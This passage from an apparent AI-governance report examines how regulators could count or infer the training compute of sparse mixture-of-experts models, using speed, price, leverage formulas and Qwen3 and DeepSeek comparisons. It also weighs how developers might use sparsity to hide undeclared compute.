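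Erben and colleagues recommend a different rule for combined models, which is to count only the training compute of the largest one. If ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, were combined into one mixture-of-experts model, it would count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They expect the combination to draw on abilities the models already have rather than create new ones. They concede that developers could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they know of no evidence that this is becoming common. If it did, they say, regulators might have to add up the compute of all the models.

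The two rules agree when there is one parent, because the dense model is then the largest and only constituent, and Erben and colleagues also count all later training that updates the weights. With ten parents, the figures differ tenfold, and how the ten were made also matters. In the second row below, the developer trained one base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then specialised ten copies with 2 × 10^24 each.

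| Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each | Every model in full | Shared training counted once | Largest model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Specialised from one base | 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |

The middle column is the most accurate record of the work done, because it counts each operation once. Erben and colleagues recommend counting this way for model merging, where a developer averages several models into one set of weights. Combining the same models as separate experts should probably count for no less, since it preserves more of each model. The Commission doesn't explain in its text how to treat a shared base, but the natural reading seems to be that it counts once.

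The loophole is largest just below the threshold. If a provider combines ten separate models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and trains them together for another 5 × 10^23, the total is 9.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest-model rule counts only 9.5 × 10^24, so the provider avoids the presumption of systemic risk. A capability test might not reveal the difference either, because ten models trained on much the same text learn much the same things, and the combination would probably be far weaker than a single model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That weakness supports the argument from Erben and colleagues if the purpose of counting compute is to predict capability. The full sum is better for checking declarations, because an inspector can compare it with hardware records.

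### What speed and price reveal about a closed model

Anyone can measure how quickly a closed model answers and look up what it costs. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works out how both depend on a model's size. To produce the next token for each of b users at once, the chips have to read weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. These can overlap, so the slower one sets the pace:

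time per step = max(bytes read / memory bandwidth, 2 × active parameters × b / chip speed)

This leaves out communication between chips and the cost of long texts. In a dense model, the chips read every weight at each step. In a sparse model, they can skip any expert that no token in the batch needs. If each token uses one expert in s, the chance that it doesn't need a particular expert is 1 − 1/s, and the chance that none of b tokens needs it is (1 − 1/s)^b. The share of experts the chips read is therefore

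1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

The table applies this to a model with one expert in 32 active and to V4-Pro, where it is one in 64.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts read, 1 in 32 active | Experts read, V4-Pro | All parameters read, V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 48 billion |
| 16 | 40% | 22% | 370 billion |
| 64 | 87% | 64% | 1.0 trillion |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 98% | 1.5 trillion |

So the same model can behave like a small or a huge one, depending on how many people are using it. The formula assumes that tokens choose experts independently and evenly. Uneven routing would leave more experts unread, and shared experts, which every token uses, must be treated separately.

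At very large batches, arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, so active parameters determine the speed again. Epoch AI puts the crossover for a dense model on NVIDIA's H100 chip at about 300 tokens. V4-Pro has 32 times as many total parameters as active ones, so its crossover is nearly 10,000 tokens. Arithmetic also usually takes longer than reading the weights when the model processes a long prompt, because it can process all the prompt's tokens at once. Prices for input tokens therefore depend mainly on active parameters, while prices for output tokens depend more on total parameters.

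Price gives an upper limit on active parameters if the company isn't selling at a loss. Erdil assumes that an H100 costs $2 an hour and sustains 70% of 10^15 operations per second. A dollar then buys 1.3 × 10^18 operations, enough to process a million tokens with 630 billion active parameters. At $0.30 per million input tokens, the limit is 190 billion. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles these limits, and cheaper chips raise them further. The limits are also loose. In Erdil's model, an efficient price for DeepSeek-V3 is $1.10 per million tokens, which would allow almost 700 billion active parameters, but V3 has only 37 billion.

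Speed gives an estimate of a model's size instead of a limit. Erdil finds that the time per token in dense models grows roughly with the square root of their size. Given a speed of 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, this rule predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion, which matched the speeds of leading providers in 2024. Estimating size from speed squares any error, so a speed that is off by a factor of two gives a size that is off by a factor of four. An outsider can easily make such an error because many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Erdil calculates that this can double the speed.

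For sparse models, Epoch AI offers a conversion to dense-equivalent size, which here means the size of a dense model that runs equally fast:

dense-equivalent size = total parameters × (active experts)^0.63 / (all experts)^0.44

How fast a model runs depends on memory reads, the number of layers and communication between chips. Sparse models tend to have fewer, wider layers than dense models of the same total size and need less communication. Mixtral 8x22B has 140 billion parameters and activates two of eight experts, so it should run about as fast as a dense model with 90 billion parameters.

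The obvious way to test the methods is on a closed model whose developer later disclosed its size. GPT-4, Epoch AI's main example, doesn't qualify because OpenAI has never confirmed the 1.8 trillion parameters that the analysis assumes. DeepSeek-V3 can be used instead, since its size is public and Erdil's fuller model covers it. Epoch AI's conversion gives V3 a dense-equivalent size of 217 billion parameters. The fuller model predicts that V3 runs slightly faster than the dense Llama 3 70B, which implies a dense-equivalent size of less than 70 billion parameters. The two methods disagree by at least a factor of three even when the design is known. Epoch AI worked out its conversion using GPT-4 and Mixtral, which have a small number of large experts, so it may not suit models with hundreds of small ones.

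Suppose a closed model produces 100 tokens per second. The square-root rule gives 128 billion parameters for a dense model, or 512 billion if speculative decoding has doubled the speed. If the model is as sparse as V3, its total could be 3 to 10 times the dense-equivalent size. Across these cases, the total could be between 128 billion and about 5 trillion parameters, and the active parameters between 22 billion and 512 billion. Training on 15 trillion tokens would then take between 2 × 10^24 and 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Factual recall gives a much narrower range for total parameters, about a factor of three either way.

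Speed and price are more useful together. Erdil calculated the setup that best balances the two for several models on H100 chips:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 |

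V3 is about as fast as the smaller Llama but costs four times as much to run, while the larger Llama costs slightly more than V3 and is only half as fast. A closed model that is both fast and expensive may therefore be sparse, or it may have a high profit margin. Erdil found that providers of open models charged less than twice what they paid for chips, but those providers compete with other companies selling the same model, and the owner of a closed model doesn't.

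## One baseline, two baselines or a continuous correction

Inspectors can use one baseline for all models, separate baselines for dense and sparse models, or a correction for each model based on how sparse it is. Correcting each model individually is the best method in principle because sparse models differ so much from one another, but it depends on a leverage figure that researchers have checked on only a few pairs of large models.

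### Four ways to handle sparsity

All the methods can start from the same straight-line baseline:

capability = κ × log₁₀(compute) + b

Capability is a score on a scale such as the ECI, κ is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds (about 9 on the ECI), and b is a constant.

The simplest method is a single curve, which uses the operations on active parameters for every model and ignores sparsity. It needs only scores and compute figures. Suppose a share p of the baseline models are sparse, with equal leverage, and that the dense and sparse groups used the same compute on average. The fitted line then runs between the two groups, and the inspector's errors are

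sparse model: inferred / true = leverage^(1 − p)

dense model: inferred / true = 1 / leverage^p

With a leverage of 7, if half the baseline models are sparse, compute estimates are 2.6 times too high for sparse models and 2.6 times too low for dense ones. If nine in ten are sparse, estimates are only 1.2 times too high for sparse models but 5.8 times too low for dense ones. If the sparse models used ten times as much compute on average as the dense ones, a line through the two group averages would be 85% too steep.

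Separate curves avoid this by giving sparse models a constant of their own:

capability = κ × log₁₀(compute) + b + δ × s

Here s is 1 for a sparse model and 0 for a dense one. The average leverage of the sparse models is 10^(δ/κ), where δ is the gap. If κ is 9 points and δ is 7, the average leverage is 6. This method requires many models of both kinds with known compute, and the inspector has to know whether the tested model is sparse or dense. It fails for sparse models whose leverage is far from the average.

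A dense-equivalent curve applies a different correction to each model:

capability = κ × log₁₀(leverage × compute) + b

The inspector reads off the dense-equivalent compute and divides by the leverage. This requires each model's configuration and a reliable formula. With the formula from Tian and colleagues there is a complication, because leverage depends on the compute that the inspector is trying to find. Solving for the compute gives

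log₁₀ C = (log₁₀ C_dense − u × log₁₀ Â) / (1 − 0.0761 × log₁₀ Â)

where C_dense is the dense-equivalent compute, Â is the adjusted activation ratio and u is the part of the exponent that doesn't depend on compute. Take a dense-equivalent compute of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, one expert in 32 active and the best granularity, for which u is 1.03. The answer is 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, with a leverage of 12. An inspector who used the leverage of 7.2 that the formula gives at 10^22 FLOP would get 3.3 × 10^24.

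The method fails if the leverage formula is wrong at the scale of the tested model, and the published laws disagree widely at that scale. The law in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski et al., 2024) is further from the rest even at small scale. It predicts that a sparse model trained with 10^20 FLOP would match a dense one trained with 20 times as much compute. The formula from Tian and colleagues gives a multiple of about 4.5 at that budget with one expert in 32 active.

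*Joint Scaling Laws for Mixture of Experts* offers a different kind of continuous correction, a formula for the loss itself, but it covers only models with single-expert routing and at most 32 experts, which don't match current designs.

The square-root rule is a shortcut to the same kind of correction. It says that a sparse model performs like a dense model of size

N_dense = √(total parameters × active parameters)

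If the two models train on the same number of tokens, their compute differs only through their size, so the rule implies

leverage = √(total parameters / active parameters)

The rule needs only the active and total parameter counts, which developers usually publish, but it ignores granularity and compute. Jha and colleagues trained one model with 8 experts and another with 64 much smaller ones, both with 82 million active and 93 million total parameters. The rule gives both a dense-equivalent size of 87 million parameters.

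### Testing the square-root rule

The rule seems to have no published derivation. People repeat it on forums and build it into online calculators without citing an experiment. When one forum user called it the current rule of thumb, coder543 replied that it "was invented years ago" and is probably no longer relevant. The broader idea of giving a sparse model an equivalent dense size is better documented. Clark and colleagues calculated an "effective parameter count" for sparse models in their 2022 scaling study, but they fitted it to experiments instead of using a square root.

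The geometric-mean rule is at least plausible. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) describes a consensus that total parameters, active parameters or both affect a sparse model's performance most. A geometric mean is a natural first guess for combining the two, and it comes close to the fitted results at moderate scale. Under the rule, leverage is the active share of parameters raised to the power −0.5. In the formula from Tian and colleagues, the corresponding exponent applies to the activation ratio, and at 10^22 FLOP it lies between −0.54 and −0.65 for granularities from 4 to 24. It moves further from −0.5 as compute grows.

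The rule is accurate for one of two known matches between sparse and dense models, but too low for the other. Tian and colleagues cite DeepSeekMoE, an early sparse model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, as comparable to a dense model with 7 billion. The rule gives 6.7 billion, which is very close. For their own Ling-mini-beta, it gives 3.9 billion, but the dense model it matched had 6.1 billion. An inspector relying on the rule would assume a leverage of 4.5 for Ling-mini-beta instead of about 7, and would overestimate its compute by more than half.

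The rule can also fail in the other direction when the models come from different developers. Llama 4 Scout, a sparse model from Meta, has 109 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, so the rule equates it with a dense model of 43 billion. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's dense Qwen3-32B beats Scout on 14 of 15 tests. (The report's text gives the count as 15, but its table shows Scout slightly ahead on one.) Training text and methods differ too much between the two companies for parameter counts to predict the result.

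### Dense and sparse models from one developer

Qwen3 allows a much better comparison, because Alibaba trained all six dense models and both sparse ones on the same 36 trillion tokens and tested them in the same way. The sparse models use 8 of 128 experts for each token. The table shows the base models, with compute calculated from the short formula.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
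|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Dense | Dense | Dense | Sparse |
| Active parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 3 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 76.9 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in many languages) | 59.4 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 67.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.8 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 59.0 |
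| MultiPL-E (programming) | 58.8 | 61.7 | 67.1 | 66.5 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 65.6 | 68.7 | 72.6 | 69.5 |

The sparse model's average is slightly above that of the 14-billion model. Interpolating between the two larger dense models gives a dense-equivalent size of about 17 billion parameters and a leverage of 5.6. If the sparse model has closer to 3.3 billion active parameters, as a later coding version does, the leverage is 5.1. Alibaba says its sparse models match dense ones while using a fifth of the active parameters, which implies a leverage of about 5. The square-root rule gives a dense-equivalent size of only 9.5 billion parameters and a leverage of 3.2. The formula from Tian and colleagues gives a leverage between 5.7 and 7.4, depending on granularity.

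The average combines very different results across tests. By the same interpolation, the sparse model is equivalent to a dense model with 7 billion parameters on MATH, 26 billion on INCLUDE and 29 billion on MultiPL-E. The MATH and INCLUDE results fit the tendency of sparse models to do better on facts than on multi-step problems, but the result on MultiPL-E, a programming test, doesn't. Some of the spread is noise, since these scores don't always rise with size even among the dense models.

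No dense Qwen3 model is large enough to match the bigger sparse one, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which averages 75.8. Extending the line through the 14-billion and 32-billion models gives a dense-equivalent size of 64 billion. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because the scores flatten as models grow. The rule gives 72 billion, so it may do well here. With this model included, the known matches are

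| Sparse model | Square-root rule | Dense-equivalent size from comparisons | Exponent that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 6.7 billion | 7 billion | 0.53 |
| Ling-mini-beta | 3.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.5 billion | 17 billion | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 72 billion | 64 billion or more | 0.45 or more |

The last column gives the power of the ratio of total to active parameters that would produce the right answer for each model. The square-root rule assumes 0.5 for all of them. It is correct to within a factor of two in all four cases, which is good for such a simple formula, but its errors are about as large as the disagreements inspectors would want to settle.

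Leverage compares designs that each make the best use of their compute, but training every model on the same text does not ensure this. Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on 12,000 tokens per active parameter and the 32-billion model on about 1,100, both far more than the most efficient amount. The figure of 5.6 therefore describes models trained for a long time to make them cheap to run. Many developers train this way, but the leverage of two efficiently trained models could be higher or lower.

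Distillation distorts the comparison between the finished models. Alibaba put the 32-billion model through four stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It trained the smaller models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, to imitate the larger ones, which worked better for them and took a tenth of the chip-hours. The finished Qwen3-30B-A3B comes close to the finished 32-billion model. An inspector who treated the two as equal would infer a leverage of almost 11, about twice the figure for the base models. The finished 14-billion model is a fairer reference, because Alibaba distilled that one too.

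Text written by other models can also distort comparisons. Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of training text for Qwen3. Every Qwen3 model trained on this text, so it has little effect on comparisons within the family. It could, however, give Qwen3 an advantage over other developers' models.

Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, is less useful for isolating the effect of sparsity. It has 80 billion total parameters and again 3 billion active, according to *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, an online table of 75 sparse open models. The rule gives it a dense-equivalent size of 15 billion. But three quarters of its layers use a different mechanism instead of ordinary attention, so a comparison with Qwen3-32B would measure the combined effect of sparsity and the attention change.

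OLMoE, a sparse model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has 7 billion total and 1 billion active parameters. The rule gives it a dense-equivalent size of 2.6 billion parameters. The institute has released unusually complete records for the model, including the training data, code, logs and 244 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Researchers can therefore compare it with the institute's dense OLMo models at many levels of compute. The finished models also differ in their training text, so their final scores alone aren't enough to determine the leverage.

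### DeepSeek-V3 under each method

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the choice of method matters. With the dense Qwen2.5 72B as the reference, V3's ECI implied 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP of dense-equivalent compute, 6.8 times what its pretraining used. The table applies each correction to that figure. Its results for the single and separate curves are based on the assumption that the sparse baseline models have a leverage of 5.6, the same as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

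| Method | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate / true |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models only, no correction | 2.2 × 10^25 | 6.8 |
| Single curve, half the baseline sparse | 9.3 × 10^24 | 2.9 |
| Single curve, nine tenths sparse | 4.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 |
| Separate curve for sparse models | 3.9 × 10^24 | 1.2 |
| Dense-equivalent curve, formula from Tian and colleagues | 1.8 × 10^24 | 0.6 |
| Square-root rule | 5.2 × 10^24 | 1.6 |

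Any correction is better than none. The separate curve comes closest, but one model can't show which method is best, because V3's index score alone is consistent with a sixfold range of compute. The most detailed method is the only one that underestimates compute. Its formula gives V3 a leverage of 12, which assumes that leverage keeps growing far beyond the range of the runs Tian and colleagues used to fit the formula.

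### Sparsity and release date

A regulator needs otherwise similar dense and sparse models to fit separate curves, but recent releases provide few. Most strong open models are now sparse, and the strong dense ones tend to be older. Of the 75 sparse models in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, 55 date from 2026. New models also benefit from better training text, better optimisers and more post-training, so a regression that includes sparsity but not release date will overstate the benefit of sparsity.

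The error could be large. If the sparse models in a baseline are on average a year newer than the dense ones and have a true leverage of 5.6, the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate could raise the leverage inferred from the gap between the curves to as much as 34. The real distortion would be smaller, because that estimate already includes some of the benefit of sparsity. The inflated gap might cause little error for a new sparse model, which benefits from both sparsity and the extra year of progress. The error would be larger for a new dense model, because a curve fitted to old dense models would put its training compute at six times the true value.

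Adding the release date to the regression helps only if sparsity and date vary somewhat independently. If their correlation is r, the standard error of the estimated leverage grows by a factor of 1 / √(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.9, an invented but plausible figure, the standard error is 2.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation.

Even among sparse models, newer ones tend to be sparser. The share of parameters active in DeepSeek's largest model fell from 5.5% in V3 to 3.1% in V4-Pro. The share fell from 9.4% in Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model to 4.3% in Qwen3.5, and from 9% to 5.4% in the GLM series. Kimi is an exception, rising slightly from 3.2% in K2 to 3.7% in K3.

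*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the base model of V4-Flash beats that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests. V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the short formula, about a quarter less than V3's pretraining. It is slightly sparser than V3, so the square-root rule raises its leverage by just 10%. DeepSeek also doubled the training text, redesigned the attention layers, changed the connections between layers and switched to another optimiser, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

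Ho and colleagues had a similar problem separating the effect of compute from that of better methods, and they avoided it by fitting their slope within single model families. Regulators could similarly estimate leverage by comparing dense and sparse models from one family. Qwen3 is the clearest example of such a family among the models discussed here, but its two sparse models have the same activation ratio, so regulators couldn't use it to measure how leverage changes with sparsity.

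Comparing Qwen3 with Qwen2.5 suggests that base models may improve more slowly than the sixfold figure implies. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B are both dense, and Qwen2.5-32B averages 68.5 on the same 15 tests, close to Qwen3-14B's score. It trained on half as many tokens, so its compute was 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, only 15% more than Qwen3-14B's. Much of the recent progress in finished models may therefore come from post-training, and comparing base models would make it easier to separate the effect of sparsity from that of release date. However, developers seldom offer the base versions of closed models.

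No published regression of capability on training compute appears to include a term for sparsity. The equation from Ho and colleagues has none. *Performance Law of Large Language Models* (2024) comes closest. It predicts a model's MMLU score from the amount of training text, the number of layers and their widths, and for sparse models it also uses the number of active parameters. It was made to forecast a score from a known design, so an inspector would have to solve it for the number of tokens and then calculate the compute. It also predicts scores on only one test, on which the best models now differ little.

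### How much sparse models differ from one another

Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral released in 2024, uses 28% of its parameters on each token (39 billion of 141 billion), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 3.1%. The square-root rule gives a leverage of 1.9 for Mixtral and 5.7 for V4-Pro. The formula from Tian and colleagues gives about 2 or less for Mixtral at 10^22 FLOP and 8.5 for V4-Pro. If the sparse curve has an average leverage of 6, the estimate of training compute will be about three times too low for Mixtral and up to 1.4 times too high for V4-Pro.

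Designers can vary much more in a sparse model than in a dense one. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) notes that depth, width and the relative size of the feed-forward network nearly determine the shape of a dense model. In a sparse model, designers also choose the number of sparse layers, the number and width of the experts, how many experts the router selects and the size of any shared experts.

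Two classes, dense and sparse, are less crude for recent models. The active share in *Percent Active Parameters per Token* ranges from 2.9% to 20.8%, with a median of 5.5%, which gives leverages of 2.2 to 5.9 under the square-root rule. A sparse curve built around the median would be wrong by at most a factor of two at either end, which is much better than using a dense curve. But if very sparse models gain more at large scale, as the leverage formula implies, the error will be larger for the most advanced models, which matter most to a regulator.

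The 75 models also provide less information than 75 independent observations would. DeepSeek-R1 has the same pretraining as V3, several versions of Kimi K2 have identical parameter counts, and some other entries build on another company's model. A regression that treated them all as independent would understate the uncertainty.

A regulator could divide sparse models into narrower groups, such as models with less than 5%, 5–10% and more than 10% of their parameters active, but each group would then have fewer models with known compute. A continuous formula avoids these boundaries and uses all the data, but it requires an assumption about how leverage changes with sparsity.

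### Sparsity as an excuse

Any correction for sparsity gives developers a way to explain strong results. Suppose a developer declares 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with a dense-equivalent compute of 3 × 10^25. An inspector who applies no correction sees a tenfold discrepancy and investigates, but if a correction is allowed, the developer can attribute the gap to high sparsity and claim a leverage of 10. If the inspector can't check that claim, the developer could use the correction to hide a large undeclared run.

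A verified configuration limits how much sparsity can explain. If inspectors confirm that the model uses one expert in eight, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a leverage of at most 5.2 at that scale. The developer would then need at least 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the declared amount, unless something other than sparsity helped. Ordinary noise can also produce a twofold gap, so the discrepancy would justify a request for training logs but not an accusation.

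The limit is looser for sparser models. With one expert in 32 active, the same formula allows a leverage of 13, which is consistent with the declaration. The joint law from Ludziejewski and colleagues gives only about 4.3 at a similar scale, which implies 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer could therefore have used more than twice the declared compute and still be consistent with at least one published law. The regulator would have to choose one formula, or a range, before seeing the result, because developers who could choose afterwards would pick the formula with the highest leverage.

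Developers could also create the excuse by adding hundreds of experts that the router almost never uses. Both the square-root rule and the leverage formula would then overstate the leverage unless inspectors also checked how many tokens each expert received.

Sparsity is one of the easier excuses to test. A developer can also attribute good results to better training text or a better optimiser, and a configuration file doesn't limit how much either could have helped. If regulators refused to correct for sparsity, they would suspect honest developers who train sparse models, and the other excuses would still be available.

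### Operations or dense-equivalent compute in the law

Since sparse models get more capability from each operation, lawmakers could set thresholds in dense-equivalent compute. The argument for this is that equally capable models should be treated equally. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is below it, although their base models perform about equally well. If the threshold is meant to identify capable models, it makes little sense to presume a systemic risk from one and not the other.

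The problem is more pressing for V4-Pro, which DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, only 3% below the threshold, so operations that the formula leaves out, or training after pretraining, could put the model above it. The square-root rule gives a dense-equivalent figure of 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the threshold.

But a dense-equivalent total depends heavily on the formula. The formula from Tian and colleagues gives V4-Pro 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP if the leverage is calculated for a budget of 10^22 FLOP, and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP if it is calculated for the model's actual budget. Under a dense-equivalent threshold of 10^26 FLOP, V4-Pro's legal status would depend on which budget was used. A count of operations is far less open to dispute. It also suits a treaty that bans runs above a limit, because a developer must know in advance whether a planned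 run is legal.

A sparsity correction would also remove only one source of unequal treatment. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B are both dense and score almost the same on the ECI, yet only Llama is above the EU's threshold. To treat all equally capable models alike, the law would also have to correct for training text and post-training, and at that point regulators might as well measure capability directly.

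An advantage of dense-equivalent compute for verification is that an inspector with a good dense baseline can infer it from test scores without knowing whether the model is sparse, and so without having to choose a leverage. But the inspector can test only a finished model, whose scores may reflect distillation or reasoning training as much as pretraining. The measure also changes what developers want inspectors to believe. A developer with something to hide wants its leverage to look high if the law counts operations, whereas a developer near the threshold wants it to look low if the law counts dense-equivalent compute.

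The law can keep counting operations, with thresholds low enough to account for the leverage of current sparse models, while regulators use dense-equivalent compute to decide which models below the threshold to test. EU law already allows this, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds. A treaty could similarly set a lower limit on operations. If negotiators meant 10^24 FLOP to stop anything stronger than a dense model of that size, the limit for sparse models would be about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP at a leverage of 5.6. They could apply that limit to all models, which would be stricter than necessary for dense ones, or set two limits and require inspectors to check which one applies.
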